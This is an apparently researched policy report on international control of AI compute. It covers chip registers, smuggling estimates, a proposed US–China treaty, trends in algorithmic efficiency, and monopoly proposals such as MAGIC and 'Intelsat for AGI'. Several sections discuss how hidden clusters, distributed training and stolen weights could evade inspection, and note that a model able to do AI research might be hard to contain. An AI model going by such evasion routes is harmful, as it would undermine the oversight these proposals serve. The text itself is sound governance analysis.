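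Epoch reached this figure in two ways. One starts from indictments and press reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or are missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. These methods gave middle estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch puts at about 25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Epoch chose the 25% figure partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

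Some individual cases are large enough to worry anyone planning a register. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of the servers in China. In another case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. These are allegations, but they suggest that even a manufacturer can fail to account for 50,000 of its chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI says is consistent with smuggling.

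An international register could do better than this, because American officials were trying to enforce rules that China had not accepted. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, where dozens of dealers trade them openly. If China joined a treaty and enforced it, smugglers would lose that open market. But neither government could assume that the other was looking for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States to suspect each other of hiding some.

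The importance of a hidden cluster depends on its size. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that limit if they used 8-bit arithmetic and ran at half their top speed. The times below for larger clusters are scaled from the same calculation.

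| H100s in the hidden cluster | Chance of finding it, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | A little over a day |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 12 days |
| 100 | Hard below about this size | About 4 months |
| 16 | A challenge | About 2 years |

The table probably underestimates the times for the biggest clusters, since it is harder to keep thousands of chips busy than 16. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP also wouldn't be extraordinary, because DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took about three times as much. Still, the table shows that a register would be weakest against clusters of around 1,000 H100s. Such a cluster would cost about $30 million, inspectors might not find it, and it could exceed the treaty's limit in less than two weeks.

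The chips that a register missed would become a smaller share of the total over time. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3 times a year, today's chips would make up about 30% of it after one year and 9% after two. Scher and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If the controlling body missed 1% of the present stock, 171,000 H100-equivalents would remain outside its control, enough for 171 clusters of 1,000.

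A register also needs to cover customers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many owners rent out access, so a machine's location doesn't show who uses it. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent access to chips in other countries, with some restrictions on who they are and what they do. Epoch's smuggling estimate doesn't include this rented computing power.

A nearly complete register of new chips looks possible if the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands all cooperate. A register of older chips would probably cover most large sites but miss an unknown number of smaller ones.

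### A bank, a builder and a treaty

An international compute bank would own the machines and let outsiders use them over the internet. Many AI developers already rent their compute, so the main change for them would be having only one supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and according to Epoch AI, xAI was the only major company devoted to AI that owned most of what it used, until SpaceX acquired it.

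The bank could cut off a customer without sending inspectors abroad. But customers would choose what code to run, so the bank would still need to know whether they were training forbidden models. Close monitoring would reveal commercial and perhaps military secrets, but without it the bank would be no more than a cloud company with a monopoly. Monitoring would have an advantage over inspecting private data centres because the work would take place on the bank's own premises, where only the host country could keep the bank's staff out.

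Countries can pool chips without creating a monopoly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that middle powers share their computing resources, including Germany's 24,000-processor Jupiter supercomputer and five planned European sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each. Members would get the benefits of a compute bank without anyone else having to give up machines.

The proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would hold chips and build frontier models. It would gather most of the compute for training and running these models at a few secure sites, starting with the largest existing training centres. It would allow research above a compute threshold only under its supervision, and would lower the threshold as methods improved. States could use the resulting models for approved purposes on chips the organisation tracked, under quotas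 that took account of each country's population and needs. To act quickly, the organisation would have an executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six western European countries jointly managed their coal and steel industries from the 1950s.

The IOCCR would therefore have a near-monopoly over frontier models and research as well as computing power. It would also do far more monitoring than a simple owner of chips, because it would watch every interaction between its AI systems and the outside world. Under the plan, states would regain control of more chips for inference once conditions are safer. The IOCCR would then need to make sure they didn't use those chips for training, much as an inspection agency would.

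The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips. A technical body would run the treaty under the supervision of a council that initially consisted of the United States and China, and each country could veto the body's decisions. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

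A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed when the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, so a treaty can't remove them, but it could stop people from greatly improving them.

The treaty would require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. To stop owners from splitting a big cluster into small ones on paper, it would count chips together if they were in the same place, had links of more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or were networked to do a job together. Countries would have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters and submit a register of them, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any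 AI chips.

The technical body could monitor the declared sites with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors couldn't establish that a group of chips was being used within the rules, its owner would have to switch it off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners. That might make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but it would give inspectors less access to the places where a government is most likely to run a secret project.

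| | Compute bank | IOCCR | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the large clusters | The bank | The IOCCR, for most frontier compute | Their present owners |
| Who may train frontier models | Any customer the bank accepts | The IOCCR, or others under its supervision | Nobody above the limit, apart from exemptions |
| What someone must still inspect | Customers' programs, and undeclared chips | How people use AI, and undeclared chips | Activity at every declared site, and undeclared chips |

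The treaty is not a monopoly over compute, if the test is whether outsiders can get the resource without the body's consent. Firms in member countries could own chips and would normally get approval to buy more. The treaty is better classed as a system of verified limits, although a monopoly would also need a register and production controls like the treaty's.

### Rationing or inspection

A body that took over all the chips would have to ration them among everyday services as well as AI developers. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably goes to users outside the frontier labs, though the labs' share is growing and may become much larger within a few years.

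The body could auction computing time, in which case the richest companies would get most of it, or it could set quotas and decide how much a hospital needs compared with a search engine. It would also have to decide how many new chips the world should make. Epoch AI puts spending on AI infrastructure at nearly $1 trillion a year, and the companies that pay for it expect to own it. If they couldn't, the body would have to raise the money itself or accept a smaller supply. Some supporters of a monopoly would welcome slower growth, but it would affect users of medical software as well as the frontier laboratories.

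The alternative is to let outsiders keep their chips and inspect how they use them. That avoids most of the rationing but brings back the problem that led people to propose a monopoly.

Scher and colleagues also consider having governments destroy existing chips and close the supply chain. A country that decided to build superintelligence might then first need a decade or more to replace the chips. The treaty allows a much shorter breakout time because its drafters want people to keep the services that the chips provide. A monopoly that stored working chips would also be vulnerable to a faster breakout.

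*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends excluding computers that couldn't support a large training run, such as an individual's PC, and then checking the rest. This would exempt nearly all owners from inspection but a much smaller share of computing power, because a few companies own most of it.

### Keeping inference chips from training

An international body could avoid most of the rationing if it owned the chips for training and left everyone else with chips that could only run finished models, which is called inference. But the same chips can usually do both, so proposals to separate the two focus on the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, which takes much faster links than inference does. Scher and colleagues suggest that with the methods of 2025, low-bandwidth cables would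 effectively restrict a cluster to inference. Their proposed treaty would also allow limits on memory speed, processing speed and arithmetic precision.

This is a promising way to reduce inspection but couldn't replace it, because an owner could swap the slow cables for fast ones and someone would have to keep checking them. Developers are also getting better at decentralised training, which spreads a run over many smaller clusters and relies less on fast links between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies decentralised training as a problem for finding hidden sites, and such training also weakens limits on networking for the same reason. The treaty restricts research into these methods to keep the distinction intact.

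Some training already looks a lot like inference. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers, scores them, and uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. Producing the answers is inference, so slow connections would obstruct only part of the process. Outsiders don't have a clear view of how developers divide their chips between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five top developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates are a useful start, but they are far from direct measurements that inspectors could check.

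Even a perfect separation would not be enough if inference itself became dangerous, for example if someone could run many copies of a capable model to do AI research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that inspection would get harder the longer capabilities advanced before a treaty took effect, and that checking how people use a model is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

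Special hardware might eventually do some of the checking. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could provide verifiable reports on a training run, including how much compute and data it used and how the model did on safety tests. The owner could share those facts without handing over the model. Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that hardware secure enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they say they know of no significant progress since. They are more hopeful about retrofitting chips, which they think could take one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, they see no alternative to on-site inspectors or switching the chips off.

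If only a few data centres had the new chips, inspectors could still match every publicly available model to a verified training run. An unmatched model would be evidence that someone had trained it elsewhere. This check wouldn't catch a government that trained a model for its own army in an ordinary data centre, because the government would have no reason to release the model.

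## How long control of computing power would be enough

A monopoly over computing power works only while training a dangerous model takes more chips than an outsider could hide or keep. An international body would therefore have to know how many chips this takes and how quickly better methods reduce that number.

### Counting the chips

The calculation is simple:

chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds available)

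Chips never reach their full speed for long, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. A chip that has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it does about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in their treaty, would take about 80 chips for a year. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 40,000 chips for a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training a frontier model, which includes the second figure.

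The peak of 10¹⁵ is an assumed round number for a chip like the H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. It is consistent with Scher and colleagues' calculation for 16 H100s, which implies a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit arithmetic. 8-bit arithmetic is less precise but runs roughly twice as fast. With the 8-bit peak, and their assumption that chips reach half of it, the larger run would take 16,000 chips for a year instead of 40,000. Finishing the same run in three months would take four times as many chips.

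Inspectors would also have to notice a cluster of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. Their main evidence is a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. In its sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

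Those results are for owners who aren't hiding anything. If an owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can completely rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also suggest a rough upper limit of about a million chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Those remaining chips wouldn't necessarily be in one place.

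A run that needs 40,000 chips is therefore probably visible today. If the number falls to 10,000, satellites alone may no longer be enough.

### How fast the number falls

For some years, the standard estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year. It comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the 40,000-chip run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after 16 months and about 1,500 after three years.

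Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then related capability to compute with this equation:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training FLOP, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. The researchers compared small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used the same methods throughout, and found an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e* to the power of 1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

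The least reliable number is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using the first two generations of Llama gives annual gains of fivefold and fourfold, while using the third gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses a simpler method. Scher chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the compute required fell. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the lines he trusts most falls about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, he estimates 20-fold, with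 an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

Some of these lines depend on only two or three models, and one of them falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that such results showed the method was unreliable, and blamed the high average on two models whose training had wasted compute. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic accepted the correction but still distrusted the method. Even so, the two made similar forecasts for the following year. Scher expected the compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected about 13-fold, while warning that this measure would overstate real progress.

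Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, has since reviewed the evidence. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, although he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Little public data exists on the compute used in post-training, and developers can improve benchmark scores without making a model much more useful.

The table applies each estimate to a run that takes 40,000 chips for a year today.

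| Estimate | Annual gain | Range | Chips needed after three years | Chips needed at the slow end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho's 2024 paper | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 180 | 40,000 |
| Scher's own estimate for MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 40 | 5,000 |

The figure of five chips is too uncertain to base a treaty on, because it extrapolates three years ahead from about two years of data. But under every central estimate, the number of chips needed for the run falls below 10,000 within 16 months.

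These figures apply to matching a model that somebody has already trained. An outsider with 1,000 chips would match a run that takes 40,000 today after a little over three years at threefold annual gains, or two years at sixfold annual gains. By then the body could be well ahead, since the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That delay may be enough for someone who worries about which power leads in AI, but it is less useful against a model that could help design a pathogen.

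How long control would be enough also depends on how much compute a dangerous model would take at first, and Scher and colleagues say nobody knows. If it took 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, it would need about 8 million chips for a year. If methods became three times as efficient each year, 1,000 chips would be enough after eight years. With sixfold yearly gains, that would take five years.

### Whether efficiency would improve as fast under a monopoly

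The best reason to doubt these forecasts is that developers made the gains in an open industry, where they read each other's papers, trained models on each other's outputs and had plenty of chips to test their ideas. A monopoly would take some of this away from outsiders.

Followers catch up quickly partly because somebody else has gone first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* explains that the first model can produce training data for smaller ones, and that its success shows the goal is possible. Training on a larger model's outputs can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute. If the body kept its best models to itself, outsiders could learn only from models that were already public.

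Some efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern network and measured how much more compute it then needed to do equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They estimate that the improvements they didn't test would reduce it by less than another factor of ten.

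Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When they extended these trends to 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together made up 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save more compute in larger runs.

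If this is right, much of the measured progress came from spending more on compute, which made a few old discoveries more valuable. An outsider limited to 1,000 chips wouldn't benefit in the same way. Epoch AI calculates that these results imply a 2.23-fold efficiency gain each year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the 40,000-chip run would still need about 3,600 chips after three years.

However, the experiments were small, using at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate by a factor of at least 100,000. Ho also notes in his review that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation, and it might help small developers as much as large ones.

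Inventing new methods takes compute too. Sastry and colleagues note that more compute lets researchers test more ideas, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that researchers could have developed half of them on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. These findings are compatible, because the half that needed little hardware may provide much less than half of the savings in compute.

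A monopoly would probably slow outsiders down, but it couldn't take back methods that are already public. It would also benefit as hidden chips wore out. Suppose an outsider has 1,000 chips that last five years and needs the final year for training. The requirement would have to fall from 40,000 chips to 1,000 in four years, which takes gains of about 2.5-fold a year. This is slightly faster than the rate Epoch AI calculated from the experiments on small networks, but slower than all four central estimates in the table. The monopoly could therefore outlast the hidden chips if it slowed outsiders enough, but only by a small margin.

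### Training across many sites

The calculation so far is for a single cluster of chips, but a developer may be able to spread a training run over many. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which spreads a run over several clusters, from decentralised training, which relies on computers contributed by a community.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents, and researchers have shown that large-scale training can work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines. Ten billion weights is small for a current model, and it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier models. If they do, frontier training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

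A compute threshold would still make such a run illegal, because the limit applies to total compute. But inspectors look for large clusters, and the treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the speeds assumed above, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 2,500 such groups for a year, which would be hard to organise secretly. After three years of sixfold annual gains, it would need only 12.

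Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing the number of chips they may contain. The second option would bring many more owners under inspection. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), another MIRI paper, argues that regulators must plan for developers who arrange their hardware to avoid registration.

### Using more compute after training

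Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so a developer can improve their results by using more computing power for inference instead of training. Epoch AI estimates that, on some science and mathematics benchmarks, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. On those tests, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match an older one trained with 10²⁵, although each answer would take more computing. The newer model would still count as ten times smaller under a threshold based only on training compute.

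This shift could help inspectors in one respect. Barnett notes that if a model is dangerous only when it uses a great deal of inference, its owner may need a large cluster that is already monitored. But many harmful tasks may be cheap to carry out. Scher, whose efficiency estimates leave out the cost of inference, cites research in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

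Inference becomes a much bigger problem once somebody has trained a dangerous model, because running it takes few chips. Barnett warns that even if the owner deleted the model, other governments couldn't be sure no copies remained. The weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary storage drive. Inspectors would therefore have to control every cluster large enough to run the dangerous model. A model that could do AI research would be especially hard to contain, because it might discover more efficient training methods using inference alone.

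### Lowering the threshold

The body could respond by lowering its threshold as methods improve. If efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, a threshold of T must fall to T ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years to cover the same capability. Existing proposals start from very different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with a strict limit on training compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. In the worked example, those limits correspond to 80, 800 and 80,000 chips running for a year.

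A limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would soon have to become very strict. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would have to fall that far in about two and a half. One chip could do a 10²² FLOP run in less than ten months. The treaty's limit of 16 chips per unmonitored cluster would also have to fall, reaching a single chip after two and a half years of threefold gains.

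Each reduction brings more ordinary computing under control. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. Many have nothing to do with AI, but inspectors would need a way to tell which. They could not rely on electricity records to find undeclared data centres, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power. One of the four sites that the satellite program missed was a small university cluster, whose users would now need the body's permission for their research.

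Lowering the threshold would make less trouble for the body in monitoring chips it already knows about. If it tracked new chips from the factory and monitored each one, its costs would rise, but the system could keep working. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

Scher and colleagues warn that if efficiency kept improving at its historical rate, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor all these machines, and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as the use of chips. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

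## Exclusive control of frontier models

An international body could leave most chips with their owners and control only the most advanced models. It would have the sole right to train models above some threshold and to hold their weights. It would need both rights, because under a treaty that covered only training, a thief could lawfully run a stolen model.

The line between frontier models and others can be based on how much computing goes into a model or on what the model can do. Inspectors can check a planned training run against a compute threshold before it begins, but they can test a model's abilities only once it is at least partly trained. The two most detailed proposals both use compute thresholds but suggest very different numbers.

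### One facility and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* calls for constant supervision by people who can stop a training run, because a very capable system might become dangerous during training. Many other proposals would have inspectors test a model once its developer has finished it. Under MAGIC, one facility would do all the world's most advanced AI development, and member states would ban such work everywhere else.

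The proposal has two thresholds. A developer whose training run exceeded the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", would have to report the run to its own government and accept close monitoring and regular audits. A run above the higher one, the "Horizon Threshold", would be illegal by default. Governments would order cloud companies to block runs that were too large, and would check that other governments did the same. Cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use, so under the proposal no country would need a new domestic monitoring system. But Google is both a cloud company and a leading developer, so it would be responsible for policing its own training runs.

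The proposal suggests that cloud companies block training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, a limit based on the frontier models of 2023. Scher and colleagues counted dozens of models past that limit by mid-2025, so applying it today would stop people from repeating work that others have already done.

MAGIC would expand slowly. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to get the same abilities from designs that people can understand, with known limits. If they could prove the result safe, they would cautiously build something more capable; otherwise, they would stop and wait for new evidence.

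This is a demanding rule, and nobody knows whether researchers could meet it. According to the proposal itself, there is little empirical evidence for its safer designs, and they are expected to carry a "safety tax", meaning that they would be less capable or take longer to build. A monopoly could accept these drawbacks because no competitor could overtake it. But putting all the researchers in one place might slow safety research, which benefits from several groups trying different ideas. The proposal's alternative is a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure.

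Companies could keep developing narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. MAGIC's first products would probably be scientific discoveries like those made with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. MAGIC would check these discoveries for danger and share them with all its members.

### A coalition that outspends everyone else

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, sets out a faster and more commercial design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, at any level of expertise, for less than it costs to employ people. He calls the note a work in progress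 and says many of its details are surely wrong.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and countries that are essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope of making China more willing to join later. Other governments and large companies could buy shares. The United States would have the most votes, though the plan includes several measures to stop it from taking over.

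The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than build its own laboratory from scratch, and would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than the companies would otherwise have done. MacAskill wants it to start soon because he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments might refuse to spend that much on one project, let alone ten times as much. He accepts that the project would bring AGI sooner, but thinks this is worth it if the developers have more control, including the ability to stop.

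The plan's summary says that members would ban all frontier training outside the project. Its draft treaty, however, would let a member allow a run above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved it and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times the one suggested for MAGIC, and the project could change it as methods improved.

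Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they stayed below the threshold and did not attack members. They would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with everyone else.

### Sharing models without a ban

Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative that would also develop or buy advanced AI but would have no exclusive rights. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, like Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries. It would serve people whom commercial developers neglect, for example because a model handles their language badly or costs too much.

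The Collaborative might also make the world safer. Governments could offer membership to countries that agreed to regulate AI strictly. The Collaborative's experts could study powerful models early and use them to fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. These repairs would matter most if training became so cheap that no monopoly could last.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Frontier AI Collaborative |
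|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the models | Its own researchers | Companies under contract | Companies, or the Collaborative itself |
| What outsiders may not train | Anything above the Horizon Threshold | Models above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | No restriction |
| Pace | Slow, with proof of safety before each expansion | Fast at first, with pauses later | No set pace |
| What it shares | Discoveries that have passed safety checks | Profits and restricted access to models | Access to models, training and support |

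### What a lead would buy

Both exclusive designs are meant to improve safety in the same way. A developer with no close rival can stop when a test goes badly and choose which abilities to build first. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* warns that competition favours systems with more computing power and a direct connection to the internet, because these are more useful and sell better, even if they are less safe. Forethought expects AI to speed up AI research at some point, and thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could then be hugely valuable.

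The larger a project's lead, the longer it can pause before a rival catches up. Suppose the Intelsat project trains a model with ten times as much compute as its nearest rival and then stops. If the rival's training runs grow fivefold a year, as the world's largest runs have, the rival will match the project's compute in about 17 months. If its methods also become six times as efficient each year, it will catch up in about eight months. If the project used only three times as much compute as the rival, those times fall to about eight months and four months.

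A rival with few chips would take longer. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. If its largest runs were also about a seventh the size of American ones, it would need about seven more months under the faster assumption, and it might not have enough chips to grow its runs that quickly. By these rough figures, the larger runs would probably allow pauses of months rather than years.

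Pausing is less risky if the rival depends on distilling the project's models, since a distilled model can't easily surpass the model it learned from. An independent rival could overtake the project during a pause, which would give the lead to a developer less willing to stop.

The plan could easily leave China as that independent rival. Forethought accepts that a project led by democracies is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. The main penalty for countries that stay outside and keep training models is the loss of AI-related trade. But Forethought also expects governments to take extreme measures once they believe AGI is close, and says some might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if the United States built AGI alone. A coalition without China might face the same threats.

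An outside rival would also limit the project's freedom to choose which capabilities to develop. The project could delay a military system for safety, but its members would object if they thought China was building one. MAGIC would avoid these problems if every important country joined and obeyed the ban, but the proposal does not specify how to achieve this.

### Every large model, or only the dangerous ones

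In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and aim to produce AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create some other potentially catastrophic technology. A threshold based only on compute would cover a very large cancer-screening model as well as one that could help design a pathogen.

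He worries most about AI research because he thinks it would bring the other dangers sooner. Once AI can do all of this research, it may improve so quickly that people have little time to learn to control it, and a small lead could become a decisive advantage.

The rule could take two forms. Companies might need permission for every training run above the threshold, which they would get if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to improve a model's ability to automate AI research. Or they could train any model without permission, but would break the law if a large model turned out to have that ability. Forethought considers the first version more restrictive and the second riskier.

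MacAskill thinks that either could work without a precise list of forbidden abilities, much as the law against financial fraud works without describing every possible fraud. Only a few companies can afford such large training runs, so the international project could test their models at intervals during training or place supervisors on their staff. The companies could still make a lot of money from other kinds of AI, and would risk prison or losing the right to train models if they cheated.

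Governments would meanwhile encourage AI that helps people cope with fast change. This might include systems that forecast events, compare policies or find agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could give grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy a system that met a certain standard. Some of these tools would be worth giving to rivals, since a country gains when its rivals also get better at finding such agreements. Outsiders who received useful AI would also have less reason to build a competing industry.

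One reader of the note doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that does AI research, and events in 2026 support that doubt. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how several Chinese developers used Claude for AI research. Alibaba used it to develop training environments and study model designs, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Other customers bought the same ordinary commercial models to write software. A rule that made the models useless for AI research would probably remove much of their value to those customers.

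A model trained for general abilities may also gain dangerous ones. Anthropic says that in its experiments, training on a frontier model's answers could help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the answers contained little about either subject. Its report does not include the experiments, and the company has a commercial interest in discouraging copying. If the finding holds, a company could give a model a forbidden ability without intending to. Forethought acknowledges that other people might also add one later by training a permitted model a little further.

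A narrow monopoly therefore looks practical for specialised systems like AlphaFold, but for general-purpose models it would either fail to cover dangerous abilities or grow until it covered most of what a broad monopoly would.

### Stealing the weights

Theft is the most complete way to lose exclusive control of a model, because the thief gets all of its abilities at once and can try to remove its safeguards. Running the stolen model may take so few chips that a government could easily hide them. The makers of one popular program for running models recommend at least eight Nvidia GB300 processors for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

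The Intelsat draft treaty requires that the models be safe from theft, even by a state's cyberattack, and that nobody could realistically turn them into unsafe ones. Forethought does not claim that developers can meet this high standard today. The plan would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, but only "if technically feasible".

A monopoly would make security easier in one way, because there would be fewer frontier models to guard. MAGIC would keep its work in one isolated place, while the Intelsat project would spread its data centres over several countries, with half in the United States. Spreading them out would protect members from each other but give thieves more sites and people to target.

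Selling access adds another security weakness, because the weights have to be on machines that answer customers' requests. Ho and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to protect these machines from people trying to copy the weights. MAGIC would largely avoid this problem at first, since it could share a model's scientific discoveries without giving outsiders access to the model.

### Copying through ordinary access

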